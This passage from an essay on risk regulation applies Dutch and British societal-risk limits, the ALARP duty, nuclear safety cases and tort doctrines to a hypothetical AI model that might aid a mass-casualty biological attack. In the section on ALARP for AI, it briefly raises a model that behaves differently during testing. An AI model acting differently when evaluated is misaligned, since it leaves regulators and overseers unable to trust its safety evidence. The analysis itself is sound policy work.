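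Article 13, which contains these planning rules, does not say what distance is appropriate or what probability of death is too high, and member states have answered these questions differently. When the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compared national systems, Germany did not assess frequencies. It based distances on reference accidents and left out larger ones, such as the collapse of a tank. The Netherlands and Flanders used numerical criteria for both individual and societal risk. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the Theory of Risk Evaluation and Management Be Applied to Land-use …*, still found large variations between countries and regions.

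This arrangement lets countries agree on a duty without agreeing on a numerical limit, but the same plant can be acceptable on one side of a border and unacceptable on the other. The effects are mostly local for a chemical plant, but an AI model released under the laxest national limit would be available to attackers everywhere.

### The sample case under both lines

For an attack that kills 1,000 people, the Dutch guide value is 1 in a billion a year, while extending the British point at a slope of −1 gives 1 in 100,000 a year. The British figure is ten times the highest limit Koessler and colleagues found among regulators for an event of that size.

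| Expert | Added yearly probability | Multiple of the Dutch value | Multiple of the extended British limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| D | 1 in 200 | 5 million | 500 |
| E | 1 in 20 | 50 million | 5,000 |

The panel's disagreement matters only if the limit falls within the range of its estimates. All five estimates exceed the Dutch value, so a regulator using that value would not have to choose between the experts. Under the British line, the model passes if Expert A is right and fails if any of the others is.

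Even Expert A's estimate might not pass the British test, because a plant must stay below the line at every death toll and the panel considered only one. Suppose one in five of the attacks A has in mind would kill 100,000 people. A's probability for that toll would then be 1 in 5 million a year, twice what the line allows.

Neither country's system would automatically forbid the release. HSE described its criteria as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense". Under Zuid-Holland's procedure, the company would have to recalculate the risk with stronger safeguards, and the authority would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The panel's estimates are good enough to justify asking for more safeguards.

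### From a thousand deaths to extinction

The published Dutch points stop at 1,000 deaths, and HSE intended its criterion only for major industrial installations. The lines have no natural end, though, and some of the harms feared from AI are much larger. Extending the lines gives these yearly limits:

| Deaths | Dutch line, slope −2 | British point, slope −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
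| 1 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 1 in 64 sextillion | 1 in 800 billion |

A sextillion is a 1 followed by 21 zeros. Even the looser limit for extinction corresponds to one event in nearly 60 times the age of the universe, which is about 14 billion years old.

Past experience can't show that an activity meets such a limit. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 100,000 throughout, they would have had about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so their survival is some evidence that the natural risk is lower. But that record barely helps distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 800 billion, and it includes almost no experience of AI.

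Calculation does not solve the problem either, because the analysis itself may be wrong. Suppose a company calculates an extinction risk of 1 in a trillion a year, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case is 1 in a million, the possibility of a mistake alone adds:

0.0001 × 0.000001 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

That is 80 times the British limit. To meet it, the company would need far more confidence in its reasoning than anyone has in a new field.

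A critic who believes the risk is above the limit can't prove that either. No test of a model can distinguish a risk of 1 in 800 billion from one ten times higher, and nobody would survive the event to record it. Whichever side bears the burden of proof would therefore lose every case.

The choice of slope also has a much larger effect at these death tolls. The British limit is 10 × N times the Dutch one, so it is 10,000 times looser at 1,000 deaths and 80 billion times looser at extinction. A decision about how much worse 100 deaths are than ten would therefore determine the permitted risk of extinction.

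HSE accepted that society rejects some risks because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". A legislature that took this view of extinction could prohibit particular activities without deriving a numerical limit from the lines used for chemical plants. HSE also noted that there are no agreed weights for irreversible harm to future generations. An F-N curve leaves out this harm because it counts only people who die.

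### Objections to F-N limits

The height of the line could be called arbitrary, since HSE's criterion rests on what ministers accepted at one industrial site. But any limit requires a value judgement, and ministers answerable to Parliament made this one. HSE defended the technique as useful "in the absence of much else". That is a fair defence for chemical plants, but no legislature has made a comparable decision about AI, and HSE doubted that its criterion was valid even for burst dams or crowd crushes.

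Another difficulty is that the limits apply to one site at a time. HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 or more people is a 2 in 10,000 chance per year, so if all 1,400 British installations were exactly at the limit, the country could expect such an accident about every three and a half years. Ownership can also affect the result, because HSE assesses everything one company controls in one location as a single site. Two neighbouring plants that each have a 1.5 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident are both within the limit. If one company buys both, the combined site exceeds it, although nobody nearby is in any more danger.

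AI has no site boundary, so a regulator would have to choose between a limit for each model, each developer or the whole industry. Because small risks from many models add up, regulators could set a limit on the total risk and divide it. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* estimates the societal risk of flooding for the Netherlands as a whole. To divide a worldwide limit between AI developers, governments would have to agree on the limit and on each developer's share.

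Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Under the British line, for example, a plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 10,000, because the line allows 1 in 10,000. A second plant could have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve just touches the line at each of those points. It passes, although its expected toll is 0.028 deaths a year, compared with 0.011 for the first plant. The test depends only on whether a curve crosses the line somewhere, not on how far below the line the rest of it lies.

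Evans and Verlander would instead minimise *expected disutility*, the average harm from accidents. A regulator would decide how bad each death toll is, multiply that by the toll's probability and add up the results. If every death counts equally, this ranks the two plants correctly. But for AI it would give most of the weight to the least reliable estimate, the probability of extinction. A 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year, compared with 50 for Expert E's estimate of the smaller attack. An F-N curve at least keeps the estimates for different death tolls separate.

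The curve can also be useful without a limit line. Zuid-Holland values the calculation partly because it shows which accidents contribute most to the risk and how much each safety measure reduces it. In the sample case, a regulator could ask the five experts for the probability of attacks that kill at least 10, 100, 1,000 and 100,000 people. If the experts disagreed even about the smallest attacks, a laboratory trial with novices could reduce the disagreement. If they disagreed only about the largest, the regulator would learn more from research on how far an outbreak could spread.

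## Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

Britain's main safety duty has no numerical limit. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually call this keeping risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company meets the duty when any further precaution would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. Even a company whose risk is already low must therefore make any cheap safety improvement it can.

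### The test in *Edwards v National Coal Board*

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who was killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make their roadways secure unless that was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that propping every roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused from acting only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

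A company must adopt a safeguard unless *C > D × B*, where *C* is the safeguard's cost, *B* is the value of the harm it prevents, and *D* is the *disproportion factor*. With a factor of one, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, much like the Hand formula in American negligence law. A higher factor favours safety by requiring some safeguards that cost more than the value of the harm they prevent.

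Under the 1974 Act, once a prosecutor has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the burden of proof is on the employer to show that it could not practicably have done more. The employer knows its equipment, options and costs far better than a prosecutor does. It also created the danger, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* describes the responsibility of those who create risks as the founding principle of this area of law.

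According to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, the duty to reduce risk applies even if nobody has been hurt, because a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough. The regulator also ignores whether a company can afford a safeguard. This partly avoids the problem Shavell identified, that liability gives a company little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets.

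### Three bands of risk

HSE's framework sorts activities into three bands according to individual risk.

| Band | Workers | Public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The company must reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | The company must add safeguards until the next one is grossly disproportionate |
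| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Regulators do not usually press for more |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the upper limit of risk for the public ten times lower than the limit for workers because other people impose the risk on the public. The legal duty to reduce risk also applies in the lowest risk band, so a company there should still adopt a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

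The disproportion factor also rises with the level of risk. Nuclear companies and regulators have used a factor of 10 near the top of the tolerable band and 1 near the bottom, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British government. Suppose a safeguard prevents £1 million of harm a year. An operator could refuse it only if it cost more than £10 million a year at a plant near the top of the band, or more than £1 million a year at a plant near the bottom.

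### Good practice and safety cases

Most employers never do this calculation and instead follow *relevant good practice*, the controls that normally make a risk ALARP in similar circumstances. For example, an employer fits a standard guard to a saw without estimating the probability that someone loses a finger. Good practice only has to be good enough, so it may be less than the best available.

Good practice has no legal force of its own, and a company may use another method that protects people equally well. But a court is likely to find the regulator's view of good practice persuasive. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court: approved codes of practice, then regulators' guidance, then other written standards, including those of industry bodies, and finally unwritten custom. For a novel hazard, good practice is usually only a starting point, and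 the company has to justify its safeguards in more detail.

Nuclear operators set out that justification in a *safety case*. The standard conditions of a British nuclear licence define it as "documentation to justify safety" from design to decommissioning, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

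- an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000
- an argument that the system meets the objective
- evidence for the argument, such as test results
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until they find the case's argument convincing. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that companies could follow design rules without examining the safety of the whole system.

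Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and some critics say they create false assurance. Safety cases can also become too long to use. Those for offshore installations are 400 to 800 pages long, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read them.

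### The 2025 review of nuclear regulation

A government taskforce led by the economist Fingleton published 47 recommendations in November 2025. It accepted that Britain's nuclear industry has an excellent safety record, but argued that companies and regulators have taken ALARP well beyond what is proportionate.

One example is the radiation dose below which ONR's inspectors need not seek further reductions for people outside a site. ONR derived it from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and a model in which each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer:

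0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR intended the lower figure as a guide for inspectors, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treat it as a target.

The review also describes good practice as a ratchet, because each new plant's precautions can become the minimum for the next. When the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor was being assessed for British approval, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after significant delay and expense. ONR (2025) acknowledged that companies do not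 often challenge its decisions.

Fingleton would also abandon the gross disproportion test. In a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. The proposed replacement is a test of what is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could foreseeably harm, the cost of the measure, and whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the change would have important effects well beyond nuclear power.

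The government accepted the recommendations in principle but softened this one. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would keep the test. They also promised shorter safety cases and an expert panel to define the three bands for the nuclear industry by June 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers) says that a Nuclear Regulation Bill might include the changes to the bands and the disproportion test.

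The regulator moved ahead of the panel in July, when ONR (2026) proposed raising the dose figure for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year and telling inspectors not to seek improvements below it. Under the same cancer model, the new figure carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times HSE's broadly acceptable level. The standard would be looser, though that may be sensible, since people in Cornwall receive about 8.3 millisieverts a year because of natural radon.

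Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. Fingleton's examples show expensive precautions with little benefit, but because they are a selection of bad decisions, they cannot show how often caution prevented harm.

### The sample case

To apply the formula to the sample case, a regulator needs a monetary value for preventing a death. Economists derive one from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. Fingleton treats £300,000 as a sixth of the Treasury's value, which puts that value at about £1.8 million, so £2 million is a reasonable round figure.

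Expert C, whose estimate is the median, puts the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people at 0.1%. With a disproportion factor of ten, the most the duty could require the company to spend on removing that risk is:

0.001 × 1,000 × £2 million × 10 = £20 million a year.

| Expert | Expected deaths per year | Value of preventing them | Maximum required spending, factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
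| A | 0.001 | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| B | 0.1 | £200,000 | £2 million |
| C | 1 | £2 million | £20 million |
| D | 5 | £10 million | £100 million |
| E | 50 | £100 million | £1 billion |

A safeguard that removed half the risk would justify half as much spending. Using the average of the five estimates instead of the median would raise the maximum from £20 million to about £224 million, and Expert E's estimate alone would account for nearly nine tenths of that.

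These figures also assume the highest disproportion factor, which might not apply to the model. If Expert C's estimate is spread over the world's population, the risk to each person is far inside the broadly acceptable band, where the factor would be one and the maximum would fall to £2 million. But the same estimate is 100 times the limit for an attack of this size under the extended British criterion for group risk. Whether the model is broadly acceptable or intolerable therefore depends on which measure the regulator uses.

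The duty would not normally stop the release either. If the model earned £1 billion a year, withholding it would cost 50 times the maximum the duty could require on Expert C's estimate. The cost would equal the maximum only on Expert E's estimate. On a lower estimate, the regulator could forbid the release only by placing the model in the unacceptable band.

### Whether expected values can price a catastrophe

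The calculation so far covers only attacks that kill 1,000 people. Suppose Expert C also considers attacks that kill 10,000, 100,000 and so on up to a billion, and thinks each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack five times less likely. Each size of attack then adds twice as many expected deaths as the size before it. The total rises from 1 a year to 127, about half of it from the largest attack, and the maximum spending rises to £2.5 billion. If each tenfold increase instead made an attack 20 times less likely, the total would be about 2 deaths a year and the maximum about £40 million. No data on AI attacks could show which ratio is right.

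The economist Martin Weitzman described an extreme version of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Limited data cannot rule out very high warming, so the probability distribution is *fat-tailed*, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the temperature rises. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra pound is worth more to someone the poorer they are. If that value has no upper limit as people approach destitution, the expected loss can be infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman did not recommend doing so. He argued that the answer depends on where the analyst caps the worst loss, a choice that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may not make explicit.

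William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and how people value extreme losses. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that limiting the value of an extra pound removes the infinity, and that a thin-tailed risk can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Ian Martin and Pindyck argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that societies facing several possible catastrophes cannot assess each separately, because paying to prevent one leaves less for the others.

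Those replies refute the claim that society should spend without limit, but they don't make the estimate for the sample case more reliable, because a finite cap can still dominate the result. At £2 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would count as a loss of £16 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's yearly economic output. The £2 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small personal risks, so it means little at that scale.

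Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction far larger. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war killing everyone would be much worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Nick Bostrom used a figure of 10 million billion possible future lives in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). With that many lives at stake, cutting the probability of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives.

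Some philosophers argue that failing to create a person harms nobody, so possible lives should not count like existing ones. Others object to any method that lets a minuscule probability of an enormous loss outweigh every ordinary concern. Economists often discount future harm. At a constant 3% a year, about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now count the same as one today. Critics of discounting object that a person's date of birth should not affect the value of their life. ONR expects companies to protect future generations as effectively as the present one, but this guidance concerns long nuclear projects and does not address whether preventing people from existing is a harm.

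A regulator does not have to settle this dispute to compare safeguards. If one £5 million measure would stop 40% of attacks and another would stop 10%, the first is better whatever the probability of an attack, provided that each works as well against large attacks as against small ones. A regulator can therefore use expected values to help choose between safeguards, even when those values cannot show how much to spend in total.

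### ALARP for AI

ALARP can work without a reliable probability where good practice exists. That would be a great advantage for AI, but it is difficult to find AI practice that deserves to count as good. The duty also covers dangers from outside a company if the company can act to reduce them, so in principle it could cover misuse by a model's customers.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for AI safety cases were at an early stage and needed more research before anyone could establish best practice. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus, and emerging safety practices that often conflicted with established risk management. Much of that practice also comes from the companies it would govern. ONR gives industry standards and customs less weight than approved codes and regulators' guidance.

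Fingleton recommends that companies, not regulators, identify the good practice that applies to them. In nuclear power, decades of published standards limit what a company can plausibly claim as good practice. An AI company with the same freedom could often choose between practices that it or its competitors wrote. If none of them ran laboratory trials with novices, omitting them could pass for good practice. The recommendation also encourages companies to borrow practices from other hazardous industries, which would be a useful check if a regulator could require it.

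Safety cases offer a way to proceed before good practice has matured, because the company must justify its own thresholds. Buhl and colleagues propose requiring a company to explain why passing the tests in its safety framework means the risk is low enough, not just report that a model passed. Their illustrative case treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. The case is based on the model's inability to cause such harm, and it expires once the model's abilities have grown beyond a stated margin. For more capable models, a company could argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably, and that companies and regulators lack the capacity to review such arguments well.

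In the sample case, even Expert A's estimate is ten times that illustrative limit. The company would struggle to argue that the model lacks the necessary ability, because the model does well on written biology tests and nobody has run the laboratory trial. Evidence that the safeguards work would also be weak if the model behaved differently during testing. The company might say that, on Expert A's estimate, the duty requires it to spend no more than £20,000 a year, which is probably too little to pay for a trial. But the company bears the burden of proof, so it would first have to show why the regulator should believe Expert A. The trial is the most obvious way to do that.

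## Negligence and foreseeability when harm is unlikely but vast

A British employer can break its duty to reduce risk before anyone is hurt. Negligence law, by contrast, applies after an injury, when the victim sues and a court decides whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and acted to prevent it. It sets no numerical limit on risk. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

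### Three uses of foreseeability

Courts ask about foreseeability at three points in a negligence case.

A company owes a *duty* of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to an article in Lawfare. If its model could help with a biological attack, this might include almost anyone. Judges can still rule out a duty for a whole category of cases. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have valid driving licences.

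*Breach* is the failure to take reasonable care. To assess breach, the court considers how likely the harm looked beforehand and whether a reasonable person would have acted on a risk of that size.

*Scope of liability*, which English lawyers call remoteness, limits the consequences that a careless defendant must pay for. The harm must be of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The wharf's owner lost because, on the evidence, the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

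Breach is the only element of negligence with a probability threshold. Duty and scope of liability concern kinds of victim and kinds of harm, so a claim over even a very unlikely attack can satisfy both.

### How small a risk a defendant may ignore

In 1947 a batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords agreed that the club could foresee another ball landing in the road, but found no negligence because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person would have done nothing about it. Lord Reid said the seriousness of the possible injury also mattered.

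The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), and won. This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire. Lord Reid explained that under *Bolton* people may not ignore a small risk without a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The crew had no such reason, since stopping the leak would have cost nothing, and letting it continue wasted oil and broke the law.

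The High Court of Australia set a very low bar for foreseeability in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). A council had dredged a channel in a lake and put up a sign reading "DEEP WATER". An inexperienced water-skier misunderstood which side of the sign was deep, fell in shallow water and was paralysed. Justice Mason held that a risk is foreseeable unless it is "far-fetched or fanciful". The court then weighs the probability and size of the harm against the expense and difficulty of preventing it, and this second step usually decides whether the defendant breached its duty of care.

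New South Wales raised the threshold in its Civil Liability Act 2002, which requires the risk to be "not insignificant". The government review behind this wording recommended requiring a higher probability than "not far-fetched" but a lower one than "substantial". The state's Court of Appeal said in *Shaw v Thomas* (2010) that the new test was more demanding, though not by very much.

For a rare catastrophe, the effect of the newer wording depends on whether "insignificant" refers to probability alone. If it does, Expert A's estimate of 1 in a million a year might count as insignificant however many people the attack would kill. If severity also counts, a risk to 1,000 people would be hard to call insignificant. The older test is easier to apply, because a company would struggle to call an attack far-fetched after five experts had estimated its probability.

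### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand used algebra to explain when leaving a barge unattended is careless. Let *P* be the probability that the barge breaks loose, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if:

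*B < P × L*

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, when wartime traffic made an accident more likely. Unlike Britain's gross disproportion test, Hand's formula gives safety no extra weight.

Calculating *L* for the sample case requires a monetary value for each death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, so an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of $13.7 billion. Suppose the company could halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $5 million a year.

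| Expert | Yearly probability | *P × L* per year | Value of halving the risk | Safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | $13,700 | $6,850 | No |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | $1.37 million | $685,000 | No |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | $13.7 million | $6.85 million | Yes |
| D | 1 in 200 | $68.5 million | $34.25 million | Yes |
| E | 1 in 20 | $685 million | $342.5 million | Yes |

The company is careful if the jury believes A or B, and negligent if it believes C, D or E. The formula shows which facts matter, but it can't settle a dispute about *P*. Hand acknowledged this two years later in *Moisan v Loftus*, where he wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available.

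Jurors rarely see the formula, and judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors also decide after the disaster, when it looks more likely than it did before. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24% favoured the precaution, compared with 57% of those who knew that a flood had followed. After an attack that killed 1,000 people, jurors might therefore find Expert E more convincing than they would have before the release.

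Negligence law would not forbid the release in the sample case. At most, the prospect of a lawsuit would lead the company to add safeguards or run the laboratory trial first.

### Whether warnings and test results make harm foreseeable

AI developers publish safety frameworks that name biological attacks as a danger, and reports on how well their models answer biology questions. A company that has done so can hardly argue later that such an attack was unforeseeable.

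Claimants have used a defendant's own warnings in this way before. In 1985 a security office within the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, warned that terrorists could park a vehicle bomb in the center's public garage. Terrorists did so in 1993 and killed six people. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority negligent and assigned it 68% of the fault and the bombers 32%. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but only because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private AI company would not have.

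A general warning shows that the company was aware of the danger, but to prove negligence the claimant must also show that a reasonable company would have done more. Test results are more useful for this because they can show how dangerous the model was and which safeguards had failed.

In principle, a company gains nothing by refusing to look for risks, because courts also hold defendants responsible for what they should have known. Failing to run a cheap and obvious test can itself be negligent. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 study by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns that developers who do not follow the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their liability exposure.

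Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. In the sample case, if the company ran a laboratory trial with novices, the results might support Expert D's estimate of 1 in 200. The claimants' lawyers could then show the jury the company's report. Without the laboratory trial, they would have to establish the danger through outside experts, who know less about the model. Evidence that the company knew about a risk and released the model anyway could also lead to *punitive damages*, which a court adds to ordinary compensation to punish a defendant.

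Companies that openly weigh a risk may fare worse in court. In an experiment with almost 500 mock jurors, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi found that jurors gave larger punitive awards against companies that had compared the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save. Companies are supposed to make that comparison under the Hand formula.

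The danger of suppressing research is greatest for new tests, because the first company to run one creates evidence against itself that doesn't exist against its competitors. Once most developers run a test, skipping it looks careless. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem for repairs. It stops claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that fear of lawsuits does not discourage repairs. The rule does not protect tests run before an accident. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or neutral experts with legal powers, must make sure developers investigate these risks properly.

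### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It applies strict liability to activities that are not in common use and that create a "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A risk can be highly significant because the harm would be severe, even if that harm is unlikely. This test also requires a court to judge probability, but only once for the activity rather than for each possible precaution.

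Strict liability would give AI companies a better reason to investigate risks. A company that must pay for the damage from an attack regardless of fault loses less by documenting the risk, and it can use its findings to avoid that cost.

Ramakrishnan raises several objections. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. As more developers build models with dangerous abilities, it will also become harder to call the activity uncommon. Finally, it is hard to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid on its own may qualify, but it is unclear whether one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software does.

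Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it discourages developers from providing benefits they are not paid for. Suppose users ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a strong reason to make the model refuse, although most answers would help people. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the information was unjustified. Shavell replies that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about medicine questions. Only a payment tied to the model's ability to answer them would, and no legislature is likely to design thousands of such payments.

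This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against strict liability limited to mass-casualty attacks, because detailed help with making a pathogen benefits far fewer people than advice about medicines. But dangerous abilities can also be widely useful. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software helps the people who fix them as well as attackers.

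### Why tort law under-deters catastrophes

The most familiar reason is insolvency, the problem Shavell described. Ramakrishnan agrees with Shavell that strict liability handles it worse than negligence. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing among three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. Suppose the developer has $35 billion in assets, and a court would treat only the comprehensive programme as reasonable care.

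| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $360 million | $360 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $235 million | $200 million |

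The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer saves $10 million by choosing the advanced one. Negligence makes the comprehensive programme the developer's cheapest choice because it frees the developer from liability. This advantage would disappear if the developer had only $20 billion in assets, because the advanced programme would then cost it $150 million under either rule, and it would choose that one.

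A catastrophe could also leave no claimants alive or no working courts. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to guard against such a catastrophe, because the lawsuit could never take place.

Negligence is also harder to establish when a third party carries out the attack. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser that they said the bombers had used. In *Gaines-Tabb v ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the manufacturer could not have foreseen the bombing and that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths. An AI developer that had tested its model for the kind of misuse that occurred would find it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. RAND nevertheless found considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat third-party misuse, and expected states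 to differ.

Even when an attack was foreseeable, the claimant must still prove that it would have failed without the model. Suppose that 10 out of 100 groups attempting an attack would succeed without the model and 15 would succeed with it. The model is then responsible for 5 of the 15 successes, so the chance that any one successful attack would have failed without it is one in three. Claimants normally have to show that causation is more likely than not, so on these figures the victims of every attack would lose, even though the model increased the number of successful attacks by half. A claimant might be able to prove causation in a particular case from records of the attackers' conversations with the model, if the company kept them.

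### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil addresses insolvency with the extra damages for near misses described earlier. In the clinical trial example, the company might be able to pay the extra $2 billion, but nobody could pay for the $1 trillion disaster. Courts can also impose these damages before a disaster, which could leave no functioning courts.

The extra damages would cover *uninsurable risk*, the part of the possible loss too large for the company to pay or insure. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance for the rest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares such a requirement to compulsory car insurance, which ensures that victims receive at least a minimum amount.

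Existing American law would obstruct Weil's proposal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would require neither malice nor recklessness. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If each of the 100 patients had suffered $1 million of harm, ordinary damages would total $100 million, and Weil's extra $2 billion would be 20 times that. The Court has allowed juries to consider harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's proposal. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harming people outside the case, and a catastrophe would mostly harm such people. A legislature might avoid these limits by replacing the damages with a charge payable to the state.

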